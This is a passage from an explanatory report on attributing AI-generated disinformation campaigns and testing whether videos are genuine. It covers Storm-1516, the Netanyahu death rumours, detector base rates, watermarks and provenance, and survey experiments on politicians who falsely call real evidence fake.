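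Scripts and formats are easier to confuse. In August 2026, according to the Ukrainian watchdog Detector Media, VIGINUM linked at least eight fake videos about the French politician Gabriel Attal to a network called Matryoshka, with high confidence. The videos imitated *Le Monde*, AFP and other French media, much as Storm-1516 had imitated the BBC, so an analyst who relied on the format alone could have mixed up the two networks. Operators also change their habits. *Disinformation update*, by the independent researchers at gnidaproject, suggests that Storm-1516 impersonated real news outlets for a time, then stopped because the outlets could easily disown the stories and have them removed for breach of copyright.

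Shared domains are better evidence when researchers can show that one party set them up. In January 2025, gnidaproject, NewsGuard and the German newsroom Correctiv exposed more than 90 fake media websites that Storm-1516 was using against the German federal election. Researchers look for sites registered together, hosted on one server or built from one template. A rival could copy a site's look but would find it much harder to put a site on the operators' own server.

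Timing fits many suspects, since anyone who wants to influence an election will publish before it. It is more useful when supposedly unrelated accounts post the same text within minutes of each other. Payments are the most revealing evidence, because an account holder who took money can identify whoever paid. Investigators can then ask where that person's money came from. This kind of evidence comes closest to linking Storm-1516 to the Russian state.

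### Who stands behind Storm-1516

Governments and companies broadly agree that Storm-1516 is Russian, but their claims about who runs it vary in strength. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) collects several of these claims.

| Who made the claim | What they concluded |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | The network is probably an offshoot of the Internet Research Agency, the "troll factory" of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin |
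| US Treasury | The Center for Geopolitical Expertise (CGE), a Moscow organisation, directed and subsidised deepfakes about candidates in the 2024 US election |
| VIGINUM | People and organisations close to the Russian government took part |
| French foreign ministry | Russia created the network |
| Ukrainian intelligence, reported by Bloomberg | Unit 29155 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, paid for the network's servers and AI tools |

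VIGINUM's careful wording reflects the French rules it works under, which have it look for misleading content, artificial or coordinated distribution, a threat to the nation's fundamental interests, and the involvement of a foreign actor, who need not be a state. It could therefore conclude that Storm-1516 met the criteria for foreign digital interference without proving that Moscow gave the orders. Using public sources, it identified participants including John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer living in Russia, and members of the circles around Prigozhin and the nationalist philosopher Alexander Dugin. It described Yury Khoroshenky, whom others had accused of financing and coordinating the network, only as a "potential" officer of Unit 29155.

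The French foreign ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025), issued as VIGINUM's report came out, is blunter than the report and calls Storm-1516 a group "created by Russia". As with Britain's statement on the hoax calls, outsiders cannot tell whether the stronger wording was based on secret intelligence.

The funding partly supports the ministry's account. When the US Treasury imposed sanctions on CGE on 31 December 2024, it said that the GRU had directed the organisation and paid for its AI server, part of the rent on the apartment that housed it, and a network of at least 100 websites. The Ukrainian claim about Unit 29155 is similar. Ukraine is at war with Russia and the Treasury did not publish its evidence, so outsiders have to take both claims largely on trust. VIGINUM noted that the sanctions could mean that CGE made and distributed Storm-1516's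 material, but that link is an inference.

If these claims are true, the case for state responsibility is far stronger than it is for the pranksters Vovan and Lexus. Payment alone would not meet the legal test, but the Treasury also alleged direction, and Khoroshenky may be a serving GRU officer. Russia gave Dougan a medal in December 2025, the same month the EU sanctioned him for running fake websites, and according to gnidaproject, CGE employees have also received a state award. These awards are much weaker evidence because, like the pranksters' Order of Friendship, they are signs of approval after the event.

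Exposure has not stopped Storm-1516. The *Report on FIMI Threats*, published in March 2026 by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), anticipated a shift of targets from Moldova to Armenia, and in July DFRLab described the infrastructure that the network had used to interfere in Armenia's elections.

### The Ukrainian lawmakers, and what "pro-Kremlin" means

In August 2026, NewsGuard reported that pro-Kremlin Telegram channels were circulating AI-generated videos of two Ukrainian lawmakers appearing to call for surrender and peace talks. The videos received about 130,000 views in two weeks, according to gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026). The reported evidence covers the channels that spread the videos but does not identify who made them.

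The term "pro-Kremlin" describes what a channel publishes. Its owner may be a Russian official, a contractor, a volunteer or someone who earns money from advertising. Showing that the Kremlin directed a channel requires evidence of orders, such as payments, messages or an officer's involvement. A channel can publish Moscow's preferred stories for years without receiving an instruction, and a state can order a video and leave volunteers to spread it.

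Two other cases show why a video's content is a poor guide to who is behind it. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a coordinated network that used AI newsreaders and scripts written by language models. One of its channels falsely claimed that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the port of Mykolaiv. The claim would have suited Moscow, and Iran had already used an artificial newsreader, but the network apparently wanted viewers. In the second case, a guest on Russian state television denounced Donald Trump for rudely threatening Vladimir Putin. The American broadcaster VOA found that the threat came from a deepfake by Ukrainian bloggers, so it would have been wrong to attribute the video to Russia because Russian television repeated its content.

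The state may sometimes run such operations itself. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported on 9 November 2026 that Russian military units were using AI videos to fake the capture of Ukrainian towns. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia is integrating AI models into its cognitive warfare campaign against Ukraine* counted at least eight suspected videos in June 2026, 13 in July and 14 in August. Most of them presumably faked captures in the same way, by showing soldiers raising flags. In one, the soldier had improbable proportions and suddenly disappeared.

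If a military unit made such a video, Russia would be legally responsible even without an order from Moscow. It is less certain that the video would be an influence operation, since a unit might also fake an advance to impress its own commanders. The institute counted videos from all Russian sources, including military bloggers, so its count does not show how many came from soldiers.

### The GoLaxy files

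Leaked documents can reveal what no analysis of a video can, such as who the client was. The best-known recent example concerns GoLaxy, a Chinese company. Vanderbilt University researchers who studied its files found that it had used AI to build psychological profiles of 117 members of the US Congress and 2,000 other prominent Americans. The Cipher Brief reports that, according to the researchers, the company had already profiled opposition figures in Hong Kong and Taiwan and targeted them with tailored messages on X. The company also allegedly tried to influence opinion in Hong Kong on the 2020 national security law.

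GoLaxy denies that it plans to use its tools against American leaders. The profiles do not refute this, because they show only preparation, and the article gives no example of a message the company sent to a member of Congress. The claims about Hong Kong and Taiwan are easier to test. If the files list accounts, messages and dates, researchers can look for them on X, and a match would show that the work went beyond a plan. Without that check, the files may describe only what the company's sales staff hoped to offer. Linking the work to the Chinese government would require further evidence, such as a contract, an invoice or instructions from an official. The published description does not mention synthetic video, so the case is more relevant to who commissions influence operations than to how they make their material.

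### What AI companies can see

When operators make their material with a commercial AI service, the company that runs it has records of when their accounts were active, which internet addresses they used, how they paid, and everything they typed. A prompt can reveal more than the finished post because it may mention the intended audience, be written in the operator's own language, or include a report to a superior.

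In February 2026, OpenAI described a ChatGPT user connected with Chinese law enforcement who had asked the chatbot to edit reports on covert operations against critics of the government. One operation involved posing as American immigration officials to intimidate a dissident in the United States. OpenAI's investigators matched some of the reports with real online activity. Studying the online posts alone would not have uncovered these reports.

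Logs are less useful for identifying a sponsor nobody has already identified. In January 2025, Google reported that Iranian groups accounted for three quarters of the use of its Gemini chatbot by the influence operators it was tracking. Google started with groups it already linked to governments, so the logs mainly showed what those groups did with the model. In April 2025, Anthropic described an operator with no known sponsor who used Claude to manage more than 100 false social media personas for several clients. Its investigators wrote that the messages resembled those of state campaigns, but even with the operator's conversations with the model, they could not confirm that a state was involved or be certain who the clients were.

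Outsiders cannot check these findings. The companies publish summaries and selected quotations, partly to protect users' privacy, and they decide which cases to disclose. They also have a commercial interest in appearing vigilant. As with claims based on a government's secret intelligence, readers can give these reports more weight when other evidence supports them. In August 2024, OpenAI banned accounts that it said had written articles and comments for Storm-2035, an Iranian operation. Microsoft had publicly described the operation a week earlier, and anyone could visit its websites. Outsiders could therefore confirm that the operation existed, and had to trust OpenAI only about which accounts had written the articles.

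Some operators avoid these records entirely by running models on their own machines. The Treasury said that CGE ran its AI tools on its own server to avoid foreign hosting companies. Others spread their work across small services. The FBI found that the Iranian group behind For Humanity used Murf AI and Voicemod for voices, Remini to enhance photographs and Appy Pie for images. Each company would see only part of the work, and perhaps nothing that looked political.

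### The Slovak election recording

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, an audio recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with the journalist Monika Tódová. Both said the conversation was fake, and fact-checkers at AFP found signs that it was made with AI. The recording appeared during a 48-hour ban on campaigning, which made it harder to rebut. Smer, whose leader, Robert Fico, had promised to end military aid to Ukraine, won with about 23% of the vote to Progressive Slovakia's 18%. Commentators abroad soon said a Russian deepfake had swung the election.

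Nobody has publicly proved who made the recording. The case against Russia rests mainly on motive and timing. Moscow preferred Fico, and during the same campaign silence the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, Sergei Naryshkin, accused the United States of interfering in the election. Slovakia's foreign ministry protested. Naryshkin's statement shows that Russia wanted to influence the vote, but not that it made the recording. Progressive Slovakia also had many domestic opponents who stood to gain from the recording, and cloning two well-known voices did not require a state.

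The claim that the recording changed the election result is even weaker. Smer had led most polls that year, so its victory needs no special explanation. The result was surprising partly because exit polls on election night put Progressive Slovakia ahead. But those polls surveyed people who voted after the recording had spread. If it had turned many voters away from Šimečka, the exit polls should have shown the loss, so their error cannot be used to measure the recording's effect.

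The recording may still have changed some votes, but nobody can say how many without knowing who heard it, who believed it and how they would otherwise have voted. In *Beyond the Deepfake Hype* (2024), Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik question the claim that a deepfake decided the election and point to conditions that had long made many Slovak voters receptive to pro-Russian disinformation.

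## Genuine videos of Benjamin Netanyahu dismissed as AI

Some voters may have believed the Slovak recording, which was fake. In March 2026, many people online made the opposite mistake about several genuine videos of Benjamin Netanyahu, the prime minister of Israel. They believed that he was dead and that AI had made the videos. Nobody had impersonated him, so there was no operator or sponsor to find. The case is useful for explaining how investigators test recordings, because experts and badly mistaken amateurs examined the same footage.

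### From the rumours to the six fingers

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, that day. Over the next two weeks Netanyahu visited bombed towns, a hospital and military bases. Journalists had little or no access to these visits, and his office distributed the footage, according to the Reuters report *Netanyahu posts video in response to Iran rumours that he is dead* (Lubell and Elwelly, 2026). It is easy to claim that a leader is dead when the public sees him mostly in videos from his own office.

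The fact-checking site PolitiFact traced how the rumour grew (Tuquero, 2026, *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*). On 9 March people claimed that an Iranian missile had killed Netanyahu's brother. Talk of an attack on Netanyahu's home seems to have come from Tasnim, a news agency linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which had quoted a guest on the Russian-backed channel RT. Two American envoys cancelled a trip to Israel, and on 11 March Netanyahu missed a military cabinet meeting. The same day somebody posted a video in which a man resembling him lay on a heap of rubble. That video probably was AI-generated, since two of the rescue workers merged and another vanished.

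On 12 March Netanyahu held his first press conference of the war, taking reporters' questions by video link. In one blurry frame his right hand seemed to have six fingers. Users on X argued that the video must be AI-generated and that he must therefore be dead. AI generation would not have shown that he was dead, because a living prime minister's office can also use AI, as his had just done. EBU's *AI on the frontlines* describes a 72-second video on his official account in which he addressed Iranians in Farsi, a language he does not speak. Journalists at the Spanish broadcaster RTVE found that the picture was real and the voice was synthetic.

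PolitiFact answered the finger claim within a day. In *No, Netanyahu didn’t have six fingers during his press conference*, Tuquero (2026) explains that a trick of light probably made part of his palm look like a finger, and that both hands look normal in the full video. Chopra (2026) notes in the AFP report *What's real anymore?* that advanced image generators have largely stopped adding extra fingers, so they had also become an outdated clue. One post that relied on this clue still drew nearly five million views.

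Other supposed evidence of Netanyahu's death circulated alongside the frame. An X account named "The Kremlin" posted a screenshot of a message in which Netanyahu's office seemed to admit it was trying to reach him, but the office's account had posted no such message. When the US treasury secretary interrupted a television interview to see the president, a post attributing the interruption to Netanyahu's death got 8.3 million views. The phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms between 9 and 17 March, though this count presumably includes posts mocking the claim.

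### The videos that were meant to end the rumours

On 15 March Netanyahu posted a video from the Sataf café on the outskirts of Jerusalem. An aide asks him about the rumours, and he answers with a pun, saying he is crazy about coffee using a Hebrew slang word that also means "dead". He then holds up both hands so viewers can count his fingers.

Viewers instead said that the coffee in the cup should have spilled, that it stayed level after a large sip, that his pocket jumped, and that stains disappeared. The stains disappeared at a jump cut, where the editor had joined two pieces of footage. Some also claimed that a screen on the counter showed a date in 2024.

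A second video, on 16 March, showed him outdoors, chatting and posing for pictures. Sceptics claimed it was fake because a ring disappeared from his finger in some frames. On 17 March he appeared with Mike Huckabee, the US ambassador, who said that President Trump had sent him to check that Netanyahu was all right. Sceptics compared the shape of Netanyahu's ears with older pictures. The next day his office released footage from the military command centre in Tel Aviv, and according to The Tribune's *Israel tries and fails to put Netanyahu death rumours to rest*, some viewers objected to its lighting and reflections. Viewers also objected to an exposed shirt cuff in a speech from the same month. Thompson (2026), in *Exposed Shirt Cuff Does NOT Prove Netanyahu Video Is AI Generated*, explains that a jacket sleeve slides up when a man stretches out his arm.

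Many people asked Grok, the AI chatbot built into X, to settle the matter. Its answers changed from one user to the next:

| Video | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Press conference, 12 March | Six fingers, "a classic AI artifact" | Five fingers, with a shadow or the shape of the palm creating the illusion |
| Café, 15 March | A deepfake, "100% sure" | None reported |
| Huckabee, 17 March | "Satirical AI-generated content" | "Authentic real-world footage" |

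According to NewsX, Grok based its café answer partly on the claim that "the original post explicitly calls it advanced unreleased AI". Grok had apparently treated a remark about the video as a fact about how it was made. Free Press Journal's *Israeli PM Benjamin Netanyahu Debunks Death Rumours, Sips Coffee, Shows 5 Fingers* includes the reassuring answer about the fingers. NDTV reported the two contradictory answers about Huckabee, who replied to the chatbot, "I should know. I was there." Both Huckabee answers were fluent and detailed, and a user who saw only one had no way to know that the other existed.

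X users can also write and rate short corrections called Community Notes, one of which labeled the outdoor video fake because of the ring. In *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*, written for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, Chowdhury (2026) describes a loop in which people doubted a video, Grok or a note confirmed the doubt, and people then cited the confirmation as proof.

The error also reached public records of AI harm. OECD's *Suspected AI-Generated Video of Israeli PM Netanyahu Sparks Misinformation Concerns* (2026) listed the genuine videos as suspected deepfakes, based on a content creator's observations. Like the same monitor's entries that misdescribed the Volkov calls and the Rubio messages, it was machine-written. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1495* described the same episode correctly and classed Grok's mistake as the incident.

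The sceptics had some grounds for distrust. Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026) notes that the lab's researchers had found an Israeli-backed campaign that used AI-generated videos to urge Iranians to overthrow their government. That was a reason to test the Netanyahu videos, but most of the tests people ran could not have shown whether they were genuine.

### Why compression looks like AI

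Looking for visual artefacts, the small errors that image generators leave behind, is the oldest method and the only one that needs no equipment, and it can still work. Siwei Lyu, a digital forensics specialist at the University at Buffalo, examined a picture that supposedly showed Iranian parents burying their children. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, reports that he found the same portrait repeated on several shrouds, faces that were only smears, and people in the crowd who blended into one another. PolitiFact notes that some generators, such as Google's Veo, make clips of at most eight seconds. A video made up of very short shots is therefore worth checking more closely, though plenty of human editors also cut quickly.

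Ordinary video is full of errors too. Video software saves space by storing a complete picture only now and then. For the frames in between, it stores instructions for moving blocks of the previous picture, plus corrections. When the file has to be small, the software discards the corrections that viewers are least likely to miss, such as those for a thin ring on a moving hand or the surface of a cup of coffee. These details then freeze, smear or vanish until the next complete picture arrives. Social networks compress videos when users upload them, and again each time someone downloads and reposts a clip.

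An AI generator can also lose a ring, because it has no real hand to film and must redraw the ring in every frame. The result looks much the same, so an analyst can't identify the cause from the vanishing ring alone. Getting a better copy of the video often helps. The ring should reappear in the original file if compression erased it, but will still be missing if a generator failed to draw it.

Chowdhury quotes Sam Gregory, who directs WITNESS, a human rights organisation that specialises in video, on "poorly grounded forensic scepticism", meaning close scrutiny by people who don't know how cameras or AI generators work. A video with enough frames will always contain more apparent anomalies, and Tal Hagin, an analyst who verifies war footage, told Chowdhury that people who learned the six fingers were an illusion moved on to the next one.

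*Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (Chen and Goh, 2026) tested how well 195 people aged 21 to 40 could tell real clips of public figures from fakes. Each participant watched four short clips, two real and two fake. They judged 79% of the real clips and 72% of the fakes correctly, and were equally confident about both. Those who relied on production quality did worse than chance, judging 41% of real clips and 48% of fakes correctly, and were overconfident. Compression damages this cue most. The test was small, with only 20 clips in all, and the participants reported their own reasons.

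### Detectors when fakes are rare

Developers train a detector on clips labelled real or fake, and it then scores new clips. Chopra reports that conspiracy theorists cited an unnamed tool that had rated the café video "96.9 percent AI-generated", while other tools classified it as real.

That number usually measures how closely the clip resembles the fakes in the detector's training data, not the probability that the video is fake. If many of those fakes had smooth skin and blurred backgrounds, a genuine clip with the same features can score very high. The café video had both, and experts thought the person filming had probably used a phone's portrait mode.

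BOOM reached those experts by sending the café video to WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which passed it to three independent teams. The teams ran tools that detect lip movements that don't match the speech, swapped faces, inconsistent pixels and the frequency patterns that generators leave, and others that analyze how a person moves. None of the teams found significant evidence of manipulation, and Netanyahu's facial muscles and gaze behaved naturally throughout. Some tools flagged the pixels around the coffee cup, which the analysts attributed to the sharp contrast between the cup and his jacket. They concluded that the video was very likely authentic.

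GetReal Security, which Hany Farid co-founded, also found no sign of AI in the sound or picture, according to Tuquero. Two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results. The professionals' tools therefore sometimes raised an alarm too, but unlike the people who circulated the 96.9% figure, the professionals used several tools that look for different things and investigated the cause when one raised an alarm.

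Benchmarks suggest that a single detector score deserves little trust. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tested existing detectors on 45 hours of video, along with audio and images, that had circulated in 2024. It measured the chance that a detector scores a random fake above a random genuine item, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Compared with older benchmarks, the open-source detectors' results fell by 50% on video, 48% on audio and 45% on images. Commercial detectors did better, with the best classifying about 78% of the videos correctly, but they did not match human forensic analysts. In a study with CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, Le, Kim, Woo and colleagues (2025) tested 16 leading detectors and found none that could reliably identify real-world deepfakes. Both studies predate the generators of 2026. Newer detectors may have caught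 up with those generators, but a good result on last year's fakes is not evidence that they have.

Even an excellent detector can mislead when fakes are rare. Suppose that a detector is right 95% of the time on both real and fake clips, and that 1 clip in 100 is fake. Out of 10,000 clips:

1. 100 are fake, and the detector flags 95 of them.
2. 9,900 are real, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of them, which is 495.
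3. It has now flagged 590 clips, of which 95 are fake.

A flagged clip therefore has a chance of 95 in 590, or about 16%, of being fake. As a formula:

P(fake | flagged) = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16

The detector's flag raises the chance that the clip is fake from 1% to 16%, so someone who reads "95% accurate" and concludes that the clip is 95% certain to be fake is greatly overestimating that chance. The detector is much more reliable when it passes a clip, because only 5 of those 9,410 clips are fake. Human viewers with the success rates that Chen and Goh measured would do far worse. They would flag 72 fakes and 2,079 genuine clips, so only about 3% of the clips they flagged would be fake.

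The answer depends heavily on how common fakes are. If 1 clip in 5 were fake, a flag from the same detector would mean an 83% chance that the clip was fake. Nobody knows the true share of fakes in war footage. Chopra reports that between a fifth and a quarter of AFP's more than 500 debunks during the war involved AI, but those clips had already attracted suspicion and turned out to be misleading. Hagin adjusts informally for how common fakes are by asking for much stronger proof that a government account has posted a deepfake than that a random TikTok user has. That is sensible, although official accounts also publish synthetic media, as with the Farsi video.

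If a second 95% detector, whose errors were independent of the first's, also flagged the clip, the chance in the first example would rise from 16% to about 79%. Detectors trained on similar fakes tend to wrongly flag the same genuine clips, so in practice their agreement is weaker evidence.

### Watermarks and the name of the generator

A watermark avoids the problem of resemblance because the generator adds it on purpose. Google's version, SynthID, slightly alters an image's pixels in a pattern that people cannot see but matching software can recognise. A genuine photograph is very unlikely to contain the pattern by chance, so finding it is strong evidence that an AI tool produced or changed the file.

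Fact-checkers relied on SynthID repeatedly during the war. RTVE's journalists found it in a picture of a blood-spattered schoolbag published by Iran's embassy in Austria, and AFP found it in a fake satellite image of a devastated American base in Qatar, as Dawn reports. The mark can also identify the company whose tools made an image. Full Fact's *Viral image of Iran footballer holding pink school bag is AI* cites a SynthID mark showing that the picture was "generated with OpenAI tools". In October 2026, Lead Stories' *FAKE Photo Shows Netanyahu In Front Of Whiteboard Plan Involving "SPAIN"* reported that an online tool had traced a fake picture of Netanyahu to OpenAI.

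A video without a watermark may still be AI-generated. Many generators don't add watermarks, including most of those that people can run on their own computers, and heavy editing can destroy a watermark that was there. Anyone planning a serious deception can choose a generator that doesn't add one. A check that finds no watermark in the café video therefore rules out only some careless forgers.

Even when a picture carries an AI watermark, the event it shows may be real, because sharpening a genuine photograph with an AI tool can add the watermark. A propagandist could do this deliberately to an opponent's evidence, repost the marked copy and claim that the event never happened. This false flag would be easy to carry out, and the defence against it is to find an earlier, unmarked copy.

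Identifying the generator does not identify the user either. A state agency, a prankster or a satirist could have made the whiteboard picture, and only OpenAI's account records might show which. The watermark in the schoolbag picture shows that a Google tool was involved, and the embassy's account published the picture, but neither fact establishes who made it or whether anyone in Tehran asked for it.

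### Provenance records

A provenance record is meant to let honest people show that a recording is genuine, whereas a watermark helps to expose fakes. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. A camera or editing program that follows it calculates a short digital fingerprint of the file, attaches a statement of how and when the file was made, and signs both with a secret key. A viewer's software recalculates the fingerprint and checks the signature. If someone has changed the file without recording the change, the fingerprints no longer match. An editor who follows the standard adds a new signed entry, so the record can list cuts and colour corrections.

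A valid record proves that a particular key signed the file and that the file has not changed since. Its usefulness in a dispute depends on who holds the key. A signature from a phone maker's hardware would have been useful for the café video, because the phone maker had no part in the dispute. A signature from the prime minister's office would have convinced only those who already trusted the office, because the rumour was that the office was lying. A valid record also does not prove that the scene was real, since a camera will sign a recording of a screen playing a deepfake.

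A missing record, like a missing watermark, doesn't show whether a video is real, because most cameras don't create one and many platforms strip such data from uploads. Gregory thinks the C2PA standard is worth developing, along with detectors that work on compressed video from around the world, but neither could have been much help to someone watching a reposted clip on X in March 2026.

### Checks of place and time

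The best evidence that the café video was genuine came from other photos and videos. Reuters matched the interior to older pictures of the café and established the date from several photos and videos of the visit that the café had posted that Sunday. Tuquero independently matched the beams and shelves to a September 2025 video by the designers who had worked there.

Such checks can help show whether a genuine recording is recent, which AI detectors cannot do. If Netanyahu had been dead, his office would not have needed a deepfake, because it could have replayed an old recording of him, as the Klitschko impostor apparently did with an interview. The claim that the café's screen showed 2024 was therefore the strongest objection raised, but the Northwestern researchers found that the screen showed a date in 2026.

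An outside check is more valuable when the witness is independent. The café's staff had their own cameras and no obvious reason to join a conspiracy, though a determined sceptic could say the government had pressured them. Huckabee was an ally with an interest in Netanyahu's survival. The reporters at the press conference were better witnesses because several organisations had put questions to him and received answers. After 17 March, anyone who still held the theory had to believe that the reporters, the café staff and the American ambassador had each been fooled by AI or recruited by the government.

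Forgers can also attack this method by faking the reference material. DW examined a pair of satellite pictures that supposedly showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian strike. The "before" picture was a genuine Google Earth image from February 2025, with every vehicle in the same position, but it showed a naval base in Bahrain. The "after" picture was AI-generated. Iran had attacked the Bahrain base, and authentic satellite images showed the damage.

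Gregory said in March 2026 that generators still could not convincingly fabricate just any scene in a real location with full consistency. That helps investigators, because a forger who chooses a well-photographed place has to get hundreds of details right. This advantage may shrink as generators improve, but photographs on other people's phones will be harder to forge.

### The graves at Minab

On the first day of the war, American strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities put the dead at 168, most of them children. On 2 March Abbas Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister, posted an aerial photograph of rows of freshly dug graves. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Rigot and Alimardani, 2026) reports that some accounts belonging to Iranian opposition supporters abroad immediately called the photograph AI-generated.

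The picture was authentic. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, compared a photograph of the same burial site with Google Maps and found that it showed the cemetery in Minab. Human Rights Watch (2026) had commercial satellite images showing workers preparing the ground on 1 March, less than a day after the strike, and rows of individual graves in the same plot by 4 March. The satellite images are an especially strong check because neither Iran's government nor its critics controlled the satellite.

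Alt News was answering a different false claim, which did not involve AI. Shashank Shekhar Jha, a lawyer and influencer who supports India's governing party, had written that the photograph showed Indonesia during the Covid pandemic. More than 600,000 people saw his post. This sort of denial is easier to disprove than an accusation of AI because it names a place and time that an investigator can check. Someone who just says "AI" gives no such details, so the other side has to do all the work.

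The accusation was plausible partly because Iran's own outlets had used synthetic pictures of the same event. In *What Happened at the Bombed School in Minab?*, Eikdar (2026) reports for the exile news site IranWire that the agencies Fars and Tasnim illustrated the story with AI-generated images on the first day, when the most prominent picture was of a bloody schoolbag. Other fakes came from sympathisers. A British member of parliament shared the picture of shrouds that Lyu examined, and whoever posted the earliest known copy said they had done so "symbolically". One Reddit user wrote of a fake backpack picture that "the meaning is real". But the fakes gave anyone who wanted to dismiss the deaths an example to cite. They also led some people to doubt genuine pictures of the ruined school, one of which Grok wrongly identified for hours as old.

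Gregory told Chowdhury that human rights groups now have footage tested before anyone questions it, because they expect any damning evidence to be called AI-generated. Testing takes time and expertise that a family in Minab does not have, particularly during the near-total internet blackout that Iran's government imposed.

Araghchi's photograph of the graves was genuine, but his caption was partly wrong. He wrote that the graves were for more than 160 girls, while the official list of names that Human Rights Watch reviewed also included boys, women and men. Human Rights Watch counted at least 100 new grave sites in the aerial pictures but could not confirm that all of them were for people killed at the school. Eikdar agreed that the pictures did not look AI-generated but saw far fewer than a hundred graves in the images released on 3 March, perhaps because they showed only part of the plot.

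## Experiments on politicians who call real evidence fake

The people who called the Netanyahu videos and the Minab photograph fake were mostly bystanders. A politician caught on a genuine recording has far more to gain from calling it fake. Chesney and Citron described this gain, the liar's dividend, but did not measure it. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno's *The Liar's Dividend* (2024) measured it in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. False denials won back support for politicians when participants had read about a scandal, but mostly failed when they had watched it on video.

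### What the participants saw

Each participant learned of a real scandal involving one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans. The scandals were over insensitive or embarrassing remarks, largely about race, gender or identity. In two of the experiments, some participants watched a subtitled clip of about ten seconds and others read a text based on its transcript. In the other three, everyone read the text.

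The researchers then invented a response from the politician. They wrote two kinds of false denial, both modelled on things that real politicians have said:

- **Appealing to uncertainty.** The politician suggests that nobody can tell what is true any more. Alfonso Dastis, then Spain's foreign minister, did this in 2017 when he answered questions about police violence in Catalonia by saying "I have seen fake photos that date back to 2012".
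- **Blaming opponents.** The politician says that enemies invented the story and calls on supporters to resist them. Jim Fouts, an American mayor, said that his opponents were releasing phony tapes of him to spoil a Martin Luther King Day ceremony.

Participants who had watched the clip read a response from the politician calling it a deepfake, while a control group read no response. Everyone then rated, on five-point scales, whether they would support the politician, defend the politician against critics, vote for the politician, and donate money. The researchers combined the four answers into one index and expressed the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. In political psychology, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations counts as small and 0.2 as medium.

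| Experiment | Form of the scandal | Gain from appealing to uncertainty | Gain from blaming opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Text | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| November 2022 (exact repeat) | Text | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Four experiments pooled | Text | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| February 2021 | Video | None detectable | None detectable |
| November 2022 (exact repeat) | Video | None detectable | 0.14 |

When a scandal is reported in text, denying it brings large gains for a single statement. In February 2021, 44% of those who read about the scandal and got no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a denial. The researchers had expected denials that blamed opponents to work mainly on the politician's own party. The effect was largest there, at 0.28, but it was still 0.17 among supporters of the other party. Those supporters rarely came to back the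 politician, but on average they moved from strongly disagreeing that they would do so to disagreeing.

It is less clear that participants believed the denials. In three experiments, denials raised support without measurably changing belief in the scandal. The researchers suspected that their question was ambiguous, so in the last experiment they asked whether the politician had "really said" the words. In the control group, 44% believed he had, compared with 36% of those who read an appeal to uncertainty and 35% of those who read an attack on opponents. Schiff and colleagues advise caution because the result depends on how the question is worded. Some participants may have rewarded the politician for fighting back, whether or not they believed him.

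The third experiment, with 2,996 people, compared an appeal to uncertainty with an apology and with a plain denial that did not mention misinformation. The appeal to uncertainty earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology. The plain denial did not earn detectably more support than the apology or detectably less than the appeal to uncertainty. The experiments therefore show that denying a written report wins more support than silence. They do not show whether the existence of fakes has made denial more effective than it was in 1970, when a politician could already claim that a newspaper had made something up.

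Two results are more reassuring. A single false denial did not lower general trust in the media compared with silence. In one experiment, the gain in support disappeared when a fact-check rejected the politician's claim, although the gain was only 0.08 without the fact-check.

### Why video resisted denial

The researchers mainly attribute the gap to people's belief that video is harder to fake than text, so calling a video fake sounds less credible. They add that a difference in wording could explain part of the gap. A politician who denies a written story says only that it is untrue, while one who calls a video a deepfake implies that somebody made the effort to fabricate it. Participants may have found the second claim harder to accept whatever they thought about video.

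Calling a real video fake worked in only one experiment, in November 2022, and that result is hard to interpret. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8% since the first experiment, which may have made the claim more believable. But the researchers also ran this repeat just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling was high, and recruited participants through a different company. In Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*, they suggest that false claims of deepfakes may start to work better as awareness grows.

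All the data come from before the public could make a realistic video by typing a description of it, and awareness of fake video has grown a great deal since then. If video resisted denial because people thought it was hard to fake, that protection has probably weakened, and results from 2021 and 2022 are a poor guide to how voters would react in late 2026.

A German experiment gives some support to this. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, suspected that the American participants had resisted partly because half of the clips were somewhat familiar to them, and familiar information tends to seem true. They showed 182 German speakers, most of them students, a genuine clip of an American state politician slurring a speech, along with an allegation that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a claim that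 the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 when they called the video a deepfake, and 2.97 and 3.01 when they apologised.

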